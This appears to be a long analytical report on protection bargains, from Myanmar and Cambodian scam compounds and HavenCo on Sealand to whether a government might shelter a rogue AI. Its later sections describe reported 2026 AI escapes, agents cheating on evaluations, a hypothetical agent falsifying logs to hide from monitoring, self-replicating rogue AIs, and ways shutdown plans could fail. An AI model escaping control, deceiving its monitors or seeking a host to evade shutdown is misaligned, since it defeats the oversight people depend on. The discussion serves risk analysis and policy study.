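In November 2023 the junta handed over relatives of Ming Xuechang, the head of the Ming family, and said that Ming had killed himself. On 30 January 2024 it put Bai Suocheng and several other leading figures wanted by China on a plane there. The junta had failed to defend these clients in Kokang, and it surrendered them while they were on land it still controlled. By then they had lost their territory, their casinos and most of their gunmen, and could no longer do much for the junta.

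Chinese courts sentenced eleven defendants in the Ming case to death in September 2025 and five in the Bai case that November. China executed the eleven in January 2026 and four from the Bai case soon afterwards. State television broadcast the defendants' confessions, and in October 2026 it showed a documentary, made with the police ministry's help, about the compounds. According to Global Times, the programme described guards shooting more than 20 Chinese people who were trying to escape.

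Escaped workers have given outside reporters similar accounts of torture and killing, so there is little doubt that the families were brutal. The official account is much less useful as evidence of who protected them. Prisoners who confess on state television are unlikely to say much about help from Chinese officials, and China had little reason to embarrass the Myanmar generals whose cooperation it still needed.

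### KK Park and the militia landlords

KK Park lies further south, by the river that separates Myanmar from Thailand. The Border Guard Force, an ethnic Karen militia under Colonel Saw Chit Thu, was formally allied with Myanmar's army but ran its own territory. It rented land at KK Park to Chinese operators and provided security, so their safety depended much more on the militia than on the government.

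Its ally She Zhijiang had built Shwe Kokko, a larger development nearby. Thai police arrested him in Bangkok in 2022, and Saw Chit Thu could not protect him there. Thailand jailed him for three years, then sent him to China in November 2025. He said that he had once spied for Beijing and that it had then betrayed him, and his lawyer asked for a trial in the United States instead.

Outsiders could also put pressure on the compounds through their reliance on Thai electricity. In February 2025 Thailand cut power, fuel and internet to five places on the border. The Karen militias then rounded up foreign workers and handed them over to Thailand. According to figures in Asia Times, about 7,000 people got out, compared with an estimated 120,000 held across Myanmar. Operators switched to diesel generators and Starlink satellite terminals, and construction continued at several sites.

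Myanmar's army raided KK Park in October 2025 and reported finding more than 2,000 people and seizing 30 Starlink terminals. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected compounds. Soldiers then blew up some of the buildings in front of cameras. The generals had a motive to exaggerate what they had done, because they were preparing a widely criticised election and wanted foreign approval, but over 1,500 workers did flee across the river within days of the raid.

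The militias mostly gave up the scam operators' workers and kept their own land. A militia loses no rent when it hands over trafficked workers, whom the operator can replace, but handing over the operator ends that income and may alarm the other tenants. Saw Chit Thu, whom the United States had sanctioned in May 2025, remained in command through the raid.

A change of commander made little difference in a neighbouring militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, which General Saw Shwe Wah took over in December 2025. By November 2026 the US Treasury had also sanctioned him and one of his colonels for roles in operating or assisting scam centres. The sanctions do not prove what either man did, but they suggest that US officials believed the business was continuing a year after the raids.

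### Where the business went

Cambodia announced in August 2026 that it had no large compounds left. By the government's count, police had investigated 793 suspected sites since July 2025, raided 624 and detained nearly 30,000 people. Michael Brosowski, whose charity Blue Dragon helps trafficking victims, said calls from people in Cambodian compounds had fallen drastically but not stopped. He has no obvious interest in flattering the government, so his report is fairly good evidence that many sites closed.

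Two months earlier, however, Amnesty International had reported that 86 compounds were operating in April, up from 53 a year before, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) adds that the government had intervened at only 24 of the 86. The number of compounds may have risen without the industry growing, because large operations appeared to be splitting into smaller ones, some in residential areas. Police may also have closed some of the 86 between April and August.

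Many operators evidently had time to leave. The Global Initiative reports that after Chen's arrest, crowds of workers left several compounds while Cambodian police were largely absent, and operators at sites linked to the Prince Group began moving staff and equipment elsewhere. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that operators moved to hotels and apartments in Cambodia and to countries as distant as Georgia and Nigeria. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026.

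A scam group brought its equipment and data from Cambodia to the Vietnamese province of Thanh Hoa, where it rented a hotel in June 2026. Police say it made nearly $2 million before they broke it up, and in October they charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese. The group had avoided hiring or scamming Vietnamese people so that the police would not notice it. An investigator in Vietnam told Le that a 15-person operation would now cost less than $4,000 to start, because scripts, stolen data and money laundering are for sale on Telegram.

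A walled compound for thousands of people can hardly survive without official protection, but an operation in a few hotel rooms may survive by going unnoticed. An operator who has spent $4,000 also has little for an official to seize. Thomas and Worrall's model predicts smaller investments where the host's promises are weak, and fear after Chen's arrest may have led operators to invest less. Cheap tools would have encouraged smaller operations anyway, so the arrest does not fully explain the shift to smaller operations.

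The people who had protected the compounds fared better than those who ran them. In January the Global Initiative found that no Cambodian politician or official who had taken donations from the Prince Group or openly worked with it had faced justice. Sar Sokha was interior minister when his ministry announced the arrest of his former business partner. In October The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) still found hardly any arrests of the powerful people whom the United States had linked to the scam trade.

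The United States sanctioned two Cambodian senators, Ly Yong Phat in 2024 and Kok An in April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*. Prime Minister Hun Manet treated the sanctions as a matter between Washington and the individuals, judging by the caption of a July cartoon from Radio Free Asia. Cambodia acted against some officials, but commentators quoted in The Star's *Guarantees sought that corrupt officials will not receive leniency* (2026) feared that they might only be transferred to other duties.

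### Abandoning the trade, or a few clients

If Cambodia's leaders have abandoned the trade, they should be willing to act against it even when that hurts their own interests. Some of their measures do seem to hurt those interests. They shut down a bank, suspended sales at Prince's housing projects and arrested Ly Kuong, a Cambodian casino owner, nine days after sending Chen away. In March parliament passed a law allowing life sentences for running scams. Raids continued after the government declared the compounds gone, including one in Phnom Penh in September.

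The amount of money frozen is less impressive. Cambodia froze more than $300 million in bank accounts over 14 months, according to the state news agency's *Cambodia Freezes More Than US$300 Million in Online Scam Crackdown* (Agence Kampuchea Presse, 2026). That is about nine days' revenue if the industry earned $12.5 billion a year, as estimated for 2023. The estimate is rough, and much of the money never passes through Cambodian banks, but a government intent on breaking the industry would presumably have found more of it in the hands of local partners.

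On a more cynical reading, the leaders gave up the clients whom foreigners had already named in order to save the rest. The patrons' survival and an earlier crackdown both fit this reading best. In 2019 Hun Sen banned online gambling, probably under Chinese pressure, and more than 200,000 Chinese left the coastal city of Sihanoukville. The Prince Group kept its casino hotel open there and, if Chinese courts are right, went on running the banned gambling sites. Chen, who had benefited from selective enforcement in 2019, was among those it removed in 2026.

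The cynical reading can't be disproved if it treats raids as theatre and the absence of raids as protection. It also assumes a single leadership with a single plan. Hun Manet may sincerely want the compounds closed because they damage trade and tourism, while provincial police and some of his father's allies go on taking rent. The fall in calls to Blue Dragon and the lack of action against the senators are both easier to explain if the government has stopped protecting the large compounds but still protects the people who profited from them.

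A trial of a senior Cambodian official for taking a scam operator's money would be strong evidence of a deeper change, especially if no foreign government had named him first. Chen's trial could produce the evidence needed to prosecute such an official, but only if China's courts let him say whom he paid, and some of those people may have been Chinese.

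## HavenCo on Sealand: a host that took over the servers it sheltered

HavenCo, a start-up that put servers on an old sea fort in 2000, is the closest recorded case to a government sheltering compute. The fort's owners called it a country, Sealand, and HavenCo's founders hoped that customers could keep data there beyond the reach of any court. Within three years, Sealand's owners had taken over the company. The fullest account is *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), by the law professor James Grimmelmann. He used British government files for Sealand's history, and company papers, press reports and the founders' own accounts for HavenCo's. As a result, much of the HavenCo story comes from people who had fallen out with each other.

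### Sealand and its owners

Britain built the fort, Roughs Tower, in 1942 to defend the Thames Estuary against aircraft. It is a 120-by-50-foot deck on two concrete legs, about seven miles off the coast. Roy Bates, a former army major who ran a pirate radio station, occupied it at the end of 1966 and soon declared it the Principality of Sealand. In 1978 a German lawyer seized the platform, and Bates took it back a few days later in a helicopter raid.

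In 1968 an English court acquitted Bates of firearms offences on the platform, and Sealand's supporters have treated the ruling as proof of independence. Grimmelmann reads it more narrowly, because the judge held that Parliament had not applied the firearms law that far out to sea but accepted that it could have. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which placed Sealand inside them. No state officially recognises Sealand, and its resident population has almost always been four or fewer. Grimmelmann thinks the family has kept the platform mainly because the Ministry of Defence doesn't want to use violence to remove them.

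### What HavenCo promised the family

HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met in 1998 on Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean where Hastings worked as a programmer. They wanted to create a data haven, a place with good computers and very few rules about their use. Anguilla was unsuitable because pornography and gambling were illegal there and a court could shut a company down. Hastings was also tired of local corruption. They considered Pacific islands and building their own land on an underwater bank off San Diego before settling on Sealand, which they knew from a book about how to start a country. Unlike Anguilla, Sealand had no independent courts.

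Their plan gave the founders two-thirds of the shares and split the rest between the company's advisers and the Bates family. HavenCo also promised the family large cash payments on a fixed schedule. According to *A Data Sanctuary is Born* (McCullagh, 2000), the family had a seat on the board, and Roy's son Michael became chief logistics officer. He later became chief executive.

The bargain was sensibly designed, because the family had to wait for its money, as the host does in Thomas and Worrall's contract, and its shares would lose value if the company did badly. But the payments depended on a forecast that revenue might reach $65 million a year by the end of the third year. The founders also misjudged who would hold power on the platform. In their business plan, they called a breach of contract by the family unlikely because "once we will have taken occupation of his island, we will control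 Sealand".

### Too few customers

HavenCo launched in June 2000 with a cover story in *Wired* magazine and about $1 million in seed money. *HavenCo*, a set of slides by Lackey (2003) for the hacker conference Defcon, describes what went wrong. The staff spent nearly all their time on the press, and nobody was responsible for sales, so they lost or mishandled most of the first enquiries. A network supplier failed to deliver its line on time, which left HavenCo with only a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection. Hastings and his wife Jo, the third founder, left by the end of summer 2000.

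HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part II*, Grimmelmann's summary of his research, puts the peak at no more than a dozen. The company advertised servers at $1,500 a month at launch and offered a $750 plan by late 2001. At those prices, ten customers would have paid $90,000 to $180,000 a year, well under 1% of the forecast.

Grimmelmann argues that few businesses gained anything from moving only their data. A firm with offices in Berlin must still obey a German court's order to produce its files, wherever it keeps them. Gambling sites needed banks to take payments, so they had to incorporate in another country, where they usually bought their hosting too. Criminals could rent a server with a stolen credit card. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land.

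This was mainly a commercial failure. In an earlier book, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu attributed more of the failure to governments, which can control a data haven through the banks and other companies it depends on. That outside pressure worked on HavenCo's customers, without anyone having to threaten Sealand. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since customers went elsewhere partly because they needed a bank.

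By the summer of 2001 HavenCo's income roughly covered its cash costs, but only because it had stopped paying salaries. Lackey was living on the platform to save money and had charged the guards' wages to his own credit cards.

### Missed payments and refused business

By then HavenCo had broken its side of the bargain by missing the payments it owed the family. Michael Bates was running the company as well as representing Sealand, so nobody hurried to renegotiate, and Lackey relied on a gentlemen's agreement that the terms would stay much the same. The family could therefore claim a large debt whenever it chose, and it no longer had much reason to expect the profits that were supposed to keep it loyal.

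In the autumn of 2001 an adviser to Roy Bates, whom neither Lackey nor Grimmelmann names, took an interest in HavenCo. He was trying to win international recognition for Sealand and thought the company was bad for Sealand's image. Lackey says that the family then placed informal and inconsistent limits on what he could host, and that there was talk of taxing HavenCo and its customers. In response, Lackey set up an anonymous remailer, a service that strips the sender's identity from email, without telling the family, and advised some customers not to explain exactly what they were doing. Michael Bates later said he stopped trusting Lackey because of this secrecy. Since both men describe the secrecy, it probably did help to ruin the relationship.

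The worst quarrel came in 2002 over films. In May a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed to stream films from DVDs he had bought, showing each copy to one viewer at a time. American courts had already ruled against a similar service for music. The family turned him down, fearing that the United States would pressure Britain, which would then pressure Sealand. They also vetoed Lackey's plan for an electronic currency backed by ten kilograms of gold.

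There is no record of either government making a threat. In 2000 McCullagh had listed ways they might apply pressure, such as restricting the microwave links, pressuring the satellite companies or targeting HavenCo's bank accounts. The British embassy in Washington wouldn't say what would make Britain act. The family seems to have given in to pressure it only expected. It had good reason to be careful. Sealand depended on Britain's tolerance and, in its own security chief's view, on British protection from anyone else who might want to seize it, and a host in that position can sell only as much shelter as its protector will tolerate.

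Hastings later suggested that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the family more cautious, but Roy Bates had said in an American radio interview the month before that he would do nothing "anti-British". Bates was a former pirate broadcaster, and the founders may have mistaken his taste for independence for a willingness to fight large states on other people's behalf.

### The handover and the lockout

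In November 2002, according to Lackey, the adviser demanded that his own girlfriend in England take over customers' enquiries and billing. Lackey refused on security grounds. Later that month he met the Sealanders in Philadelphia and learned that they wanted the company. The two sides agreed that Sealand would run it, issue the shares that investors and staff had never received, and repay all creditors at the same rate. Lackey would sell HavenCo's services as an independent reseller. He flew back, collected his belongings, handed over administrative access to the servers and left some of his own machines on the platform as part of the deal.

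Lackey says Michael Bates and his advisers broke the agreement within five days. They refused to let him resell services, tried to hold him to a non-compete agreement he had never signed, and kept his machines. They also changed the passwords, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Lackey said HavenCo owed him $220,000 and he had received none of it. When a reporter asked, a representative replied that Lackey no longer worked there and had no valid visa to return. Mother Jones' *The World's Most Notorious Micronation Has the Secret to Protecting Your Data* dates the deal to May 2002, but Lackey's slides and Grimmelmann date it to November.

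The details of the lockout rest almost entirely on Lackey's word. Michael Bates disputes his account and says that he too put much time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing back. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported in August 2003 that HavenCo denied Lackey's allegations and called itself a viable business. Lackey was building a rival hosting company, so he had a motive to warn customers away from HavenCo. He also admitted that HavenCo had told visiting journalists that racks of machines filled one of the fort's legs, when it had only five mostly empty racks upstairs. The false claim counts against his general honesty, but his admitting it suggests that he was willing to embarrass himself by 2003. Both sides agree that Sealand ended up with the company and Lackey was shut out, but they disagree about who wronged whom.

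Lackey called the company "effectively nationalized", but HavenCo had defaulted first and he had agreed to the transfer, so the takeover was not necessarily expropriation. It does resemble a hold-up, since the host took control of equipment installed on its territory and the investors got nothing. The complaint that looks most like expropriation is that Sealand took the business without issuing the shares or paying the debts it had accepted in return.

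The hold-up inequality explains why the family might have done this even though it could not run the business well. The payments it could expect from keeping its word had shrunk to almost nothing, and nobody was going to punish it for breaking the deal. Lackey also made the deal easier to break by delivering his side first. The family needed him while he alone understood the systems and held the passwords, but after he handed over access and left, he had only a promise to rely on. He drew a similar lesson, that only force can make people keep a one-off agreement.

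### What the family got

The family gained little from the takeover. Almost everyone who understood the technology had gone, and Lackey, who was not a neutral source, thought only about six customers were left by August 2003. In July 2004 an outsider, Jakma (2004), wrote on a network operators' mailing list that HavenCo's website did not appear to be on Sealand and that two of the servers needed to direct traffic to its addresses were not working. By 2006 the company was hosting from London. New terms in 2007 banned copyright infringement and any pornography illegal in the European Union, which removed much of the reason for a data haven. The website disappeared in November 2008, as Libbenga (2008) reported at the time in *Offshore hosting firm HavenCo lost at sea*.

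The takeover may only have hastened this decline. Lackey had already decided to leave gradually, and the company was barely surviving on unpaid labour. If the family had kept every promise, HavenCo would probably still have closed, though its creditors might have recovered something.

Roy Bates's grandson James and one of the original investors relaunched HavenCo in 2013. Mother Jones reports that the new company put its servers in the United States and the European Union and planned to use Sealand only for data kept offline, such as encryption keys.

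### Escaping many governments and depending on one

Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because of too little law. To escape the laws of ordinary countries, it needed international law to treat Sealand as a state. But if Sealand was a sovereign state, no outside law protected HavenCo from the Bates family. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* explains that suing on Sealand after the lockout was pointless because the prince was also head of the judiciary. Suing anywhere else would have conceded that foreign courts had power over Sealand, and HavenCo had promised its customers that they did not.

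The argument is persuasive about the lockout, though HavenCo's insolvency also discouraged a lawsuit. Lackey said that suing would probably settle the question of Sealand's sovereignty in the wrong way, but he also said that it would cost more than he could recover, because HavenCo had no assets. The company was incorporated in Cyprus by then and had registered in England, so he might have found a court willing to hear him, but even an excellent court could not have made an insolvent company pay its debts. The lack of law on Sealand also does not explain most of the shortage of customers, who had their own reasons to stay on land.

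HavenCo is also a weak guide to how a real government would behave. Sealand's ruler had no ministries, army or voters, and a single family quarrel could change Sealand's whole policy. The known debts were in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than al-Qaeda paid the Taliban each year. No great power tried to close HavenCo, so it does not show whether the family would have resisted a serious threat. The case is better evidence of how vague terms and unpaid debts can spoil a bargain between people who began as friends.

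### Servers under a treaty

Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg, at a site it calls a data embassy, under a much stronger promise than Sealand gave HavenCo. e-Estonia (2020), a publication about the country's digital services, lists ten sets of records that Estonia backs up there, including the land and population registers, so that the state could keep working if it lost its computers at home. Euronews (2019) reported that Estonia paid Luxembourg between €200,000 and €300,000 a year, probably more than all of HavenCo's customers paid together.

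The prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed the treaty in June 2017. Its text is in Luxembourg's approval bill, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017). Luxembourg officials may not enter the rooms without Estonia's consent, except in a fire or similar emergency. The equipment is immune from legal process, and the data count as Estonia's archives, which nobody may search or seize. Either side must give 24 months' notice to end the arrangement, and Luxembourg must then return the equipment and data to Estonia's representative. Lackey's machines had no such protection when he left Sealand.

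Specific promises in the treaty protect Estonia's servers in Luxembourg. In its explanation of the bill, the Luxembourg government states that the site is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it. Luxembourg law fills any gaps left by international and European law. Estonia's chief information officer therefore went too far in telling Euronews that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction".

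If Luxembourg broke the treaty's terms, Estonia could take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would be final. If Luxembourg refused to appoint its arbitrator, Estonia could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to do so. This is far more than HavenCo had, but the arbitrators have no police and could not force open a locked server room. The treaty is therefore also a self-enforcing agreement, and the rent is too small to make Luxembourg keep it. Luxembourg's government wants the country to become a centre of digital trust and already hosts data centres for international organisations. Monaco opened an e-embassy there in 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Seizing Estonia's servers would frighten those clients and offend a fellow member of the European Union. Luxembourg would also gain very little, because Estonia has the original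 data at home.

The treaty binds Estonia and Luxembourg as states, so it did not lapse when the prime ministers who signed it left office. HavenCo, as a private company, could not have obtained such a treaty, and its customers would have had trouble with the terms, which let Estonia use the rooms only for the agreed purpose and in keeping with international law. Hardly any other government would therefore object to the data Luxembourg has promised to protect, so its promise is much easier to keep than the one HavenCo wanted from the Bates family.

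## Scenario studies and exercises on rogue AI, and what they assume about host governments

As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign of any government knowingly sheltering a rogue AI. Since protection bargains are usually secret, this is only weak evidence that none exists. What is known about AI systems as clients comes from forecasts, crisis exercises and emergency plans. These focus mostly on how an AI might escape or how people could stop it, and contain little about the government on whose territory it would be running.

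### The escapes of 2026

The AI systems that escaped in 2026 had no host government. Rep. Lieu's office recounts that OpenAI's most powerful models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and roamed the internet for four days. They used exposed logins to get into at least four online services. Greenbaum (2026), in *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites*, reported a later incident that targeted government sites and noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google had made similar admissions about their own systems.

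Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by 9 September and objected that the word "rogue" makes software sound like a person. A four-day escape falls far short of a protection bargain, which requires a client to hold money, keep paying it, and stay in one place long enough to need protection.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analysed in 2024 how AI agents might copy themselves and survive without human help. *Landmark new METR report*, by 80,000 Hours, discusses METR's later work on whether AIs could start "rogue deployments" inside the companies that develop them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours thinks training gives models a motive to take extra compute, because it rewards them for solving problems by any means they can find. An AI that can run unnoticed on its developer's chips has no reason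 to pay a government for protection, at least until the developer finds it.

### A welcome without terms

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is an online scenario that branches from *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. In it, a developer releases a capable model to the public in mid-2026. People set copies loose, often with some cryptocurrency to get started, and the copies earn money, rent compute and multiply. By early 2027 many countries have made it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, but "some nations simply embrace the enhanced labor force".

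The scenario covers these nations in only half a sentence, without naming them or explaining what they would do if a stronger country threatened them. It also assumes that each nation's decision is settled, although a minister who welcomed the AIs might have a successor who wanted to sell them. The AIs' labour is at least a plausible reason for a host to keep its word, since the host benefits only while they keep working. But a government that could seize the computers and run the same model itself might get the work without the bargain.

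A cloud company in the same scenario behaves much more like the hosts in the historical cases. Copies of Agent-2, a leading American model that the government has deployed for cyberwarfare, rent compute from several providers. One provider notices several accounts making large purchases in cryptocurrency and running programs that need an unusual amount of memory, and realises that the customer may be a highly capable AI. The company, or someone who works there, then copies the model weights and sells access to them on the dark web.

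The company keeps quiet because it expects the authorities to confiscate the system and pay nothing for it. The outcome depends heavily on that assumption, because a reward larger than the likely profit from selling access would give the same greedy company a reason to call the authorities. The scenario's governments instead require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, and companies that profit from rogue AIs strongly oppose the rule.

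This betrayal spreads the client more widely. Once Agent-2's weights are for sale, anyone with enough compute can run it within a month of the cyberwarfare deployment. A host could take Vesco's or bin Laden's money or freedom, but it could not copy them and sell the copies. It is unclear whether an AI would see being copied and sold as a disaster or as a free expansion, and its view would affect how much it would give up to prevent it.

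States have a larger role in the scenario as sponsors. About 20% of the rogue AIs in November 2026 begin with state resources, because governments want cyberweapons that are hard to trace back to them. In these cases money goes from the state to the AI, as it went from Pakistan's army to Lashkar-e-Tayyiba. A government that launches such an AI may later struggle to control it, but has not sold it protection.

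In the same part of the scenario, there are about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026. That month has passed, and nothing on the public record comes close to that figure. Secrecy can't easily explain the gap, because in the scenario news outlets discuss the rogue AIs and governments set up teams to hunt them. The forecast was therefore wrong about at least the date. The dishonest cloud company is still as believable as before, since its motives would be much the same in 2028, but the error is a good reason not to treat the scenario's percentages as probabilities.

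### Why the stories skip the bargain

Other fictional escapes mostly involve AIs that would have little need for a protector. An AI called Clippy evades identity checks, raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme and takes control of a billion devices. Another, U3, escapes onto the internet unnoticed, stirs up conflict between the United States and China, and recruits criminal groups and cults. A third, ALICE, threatens people and attacks infrastructure, then takes its demands directly to the American president.

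In a fourth story, much weaker AIs spread through the internet like a computer worm. Governments rush to nationalise compute and telecommunications in response, and strong states later use AI to conquer their failed neighbours. A weak government in that world would struggle to keep its own territory, let alone shelter anyone else there.

A protection bargain would make most sense for an AI between these extremes, one that can earn money and negotiate but still depends on a building that soldiers could enter. The stories tend to pass through this stage quickly or skip it, perhaps because their writers expected AI to improve too fast for the stage to last. If so, a bargain might not last long either, because a very capable AI could stop needing its host before the host had any reason to betray it.

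### The White House exercise

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has tested how people might respond to a rogue AI in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. Each group played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. About 50 people took part, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

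In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

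The players first needed evidence of who had attacked. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help very quickly to lock down networks. The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

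The players also asked for ways to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, backups for critical infrastructure, and a back channel to China set up before any crisis. They wanted options for deterring states that might take advantage of the chaos. They also wanted ways to attack the AI itself, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They included isolating data centres that might be compromised among the responses that would be useful whoever was to blame.

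No government shelters the agents in this exercise, so the players never had to decide what to demand from one. To make that decision, even after learning that an AI had carried out the attack, they would have needed to know whether the host wanted the AI there and could remove it, as with human clients. A government that the AI had deceived would need evidence and technical help instead of threats. A guilty host could easily claim to be another victim, since similar attacks were reported everywhere.

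The exercise is useful for finding gaps like this one. Smith and colleagues explain that games help when people do not yet understand which factors matter in a problem or how they are related. But the designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, so the players were almost certain to ask for it. The more informative result is how sharply their plans conflicted once they considered each suspect.

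The exercise cannot show how likely a rogue AI is, because the script produced one in all four runs. It also cannot show how often a host would give way, and more runs would not help with either question. If someone played the host's president, with an income from the AI and rivals in his own army, the exercise could at least show which offers and threats the American players had failed to prepare. The players' choices would still depend on the income and rivals that the designers gave the president.

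### Plans that stop at the border

American officials might struggle to stop a rogue AI even in their own country. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut its power fast enough. Backup generators could keep the AI running, as backup power did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. The right building could also be hard to find. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so the AI could be in one of many small sites that attract little attention.

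Colgan and colleagues focus on the same middle range that the stories neglect, a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In their example, a company adapts a leading model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also falsifies its logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The AI already has an income, but it has deceived the people housing it, so it has not needed to buy their consent.

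The last of the six steps in their plan is to cut the power, which they note could fail if the AI had access to compute outside American jurisdiction. They leave out international coordination, which is reasonable for research on American law, but readers could conclude that an AI that gets abroad is safe there. The law of the country it reaches might allow a much faster shutdown, and that country's government might be willing to order one in exchange for something it wants. Cambodia sheltered Chen Zhi for only twelve weeks after the United States unsealed its charges against him.

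Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also sets geopolitics aside, but he expects a dangerous AI to spread across borders, so that stopping it would take "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". His mildest measures disrupt at most one data centre. The next level includes shutting down groups of data centres and parts of the network, and the most extreme includes shutting off power on a scale that could harm billions of people.

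He points out that the middle level works only if the AI depends on equipment that the authorities can reach and control. He worries mainly that the AI might have spread to consumer devices, but a data centre under foreign protection would cause the same difficulty. He also warns that lifting the restrictions before destroying the AI would put everyone back where they started. A host with the last working copy could therefore demand a very high price, because every extra day of disruption would harm other countries. The host would have to believe that those countries would rather pay than attack.

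Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three measures that one country could in principle take alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. According to Gruetzemacher, the tools include a program that would hunt down and destroy the rogue AI, and another that would crowd it out by competing for the same computers. Vermeer was unsure that the second program could compete well enough, and he considered a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult.

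All three options bypass a host government instead of persuading it. They, and the pulse especially, would also hurt or endanger many countries that had nothing to do with the AI, so a host might doubt that anyone would use them on its account. A threat to bomb one data centre would probably be easier to believe.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend better international coordination and closer tracking of compute. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Coordination suits governments that all want the AI stopped, but a government that earns money from the AI might join the meetings and pass on what it heard to the AI, much as some officials in Mexico and Cambodia allegedly sold warnings of police raids.

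### Weak governments as victims

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats fragile states mainly as places where an AI could go wrong without anyone noticing. The report, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that governments with few inspectors and little technical expertise are badly placed to catch a deceptive system. In its example, an AI that distributes humanitarian aid learns to favour fast deliveries and neglects people who are hard to reach.

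The report lists seven warning signs that people may be losing control of an AI. The closest to a protection bargain is unauthorised resource acquisition, which includes gaining access to restricted networks and manipulating people into helping. An AI that paid officials openly and kept its promises would not need to manipulate them. Investigators who looked only for hacking and deception might therefore miss it, and would do better to trace its payments.

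Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority. This is a judgement about how much risk people should accept, not an estimate of the risk. Estimating the risk from an AI sheltered by a government would also require the probability that a government would knowingly take one in, and there are no recorded cases on which to base that figure.

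The same shortages that leave a government unable to detect a rogue AI could make its officials willing to sell protection to one they discovered. An underpaid official who found such a system on a ministry's servers would face much the same choice as the cloud company in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*. He could report it, perhaps for no reward, or keep quiet and ask it for money.

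## Which patterns would apply to a government sheltering compute

A minister who sold shelter to a data centre would have strong leverage over his client, because the building would stand on his government's land and run on its electricity. How the bargain ended would depend partly on the client. A company might use the site to avoid a law at home, a criminal group might run fraud or cyberattacks from it, and a rogue AI might need it just to keep running.

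### A site that can neither move nor hide

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates its data centre figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

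A weak government's client would probably start smaller. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt, so a 100 MW site would cost about $3.8 billion. Nearly a third of the money would go into land, buildings and utility works, which the client could not take away. The rest would buy servers and network equipment, which the client could move by lorry, but only through a port or border post that the host controls.

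Satellites can usually spot a large site by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation, but Epoch AI thinks its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, and it often misses sites below 100 MW. Even the host government can struggle to find very small sites. According to DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025), Malaysia's national electricity company has detected 13,827 premises that it suspects of illegal cryptocurrency mining, and it lost more than $1 billion to stolen power between 2020 and August 2025. A criminal group with modest needs might therefore do without a protector, as some scam operators did when they moved into hotel rooms, but a client that needs thousands of AI chips in one place could not.

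Few governments have a site with AI chips to offer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found public cloud sites in 39 countries, 30 of which had sites offering GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. It also cites figures that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. These counts leave out many private sites, but most weak host governments would still have to import the chips or let the client bring them.

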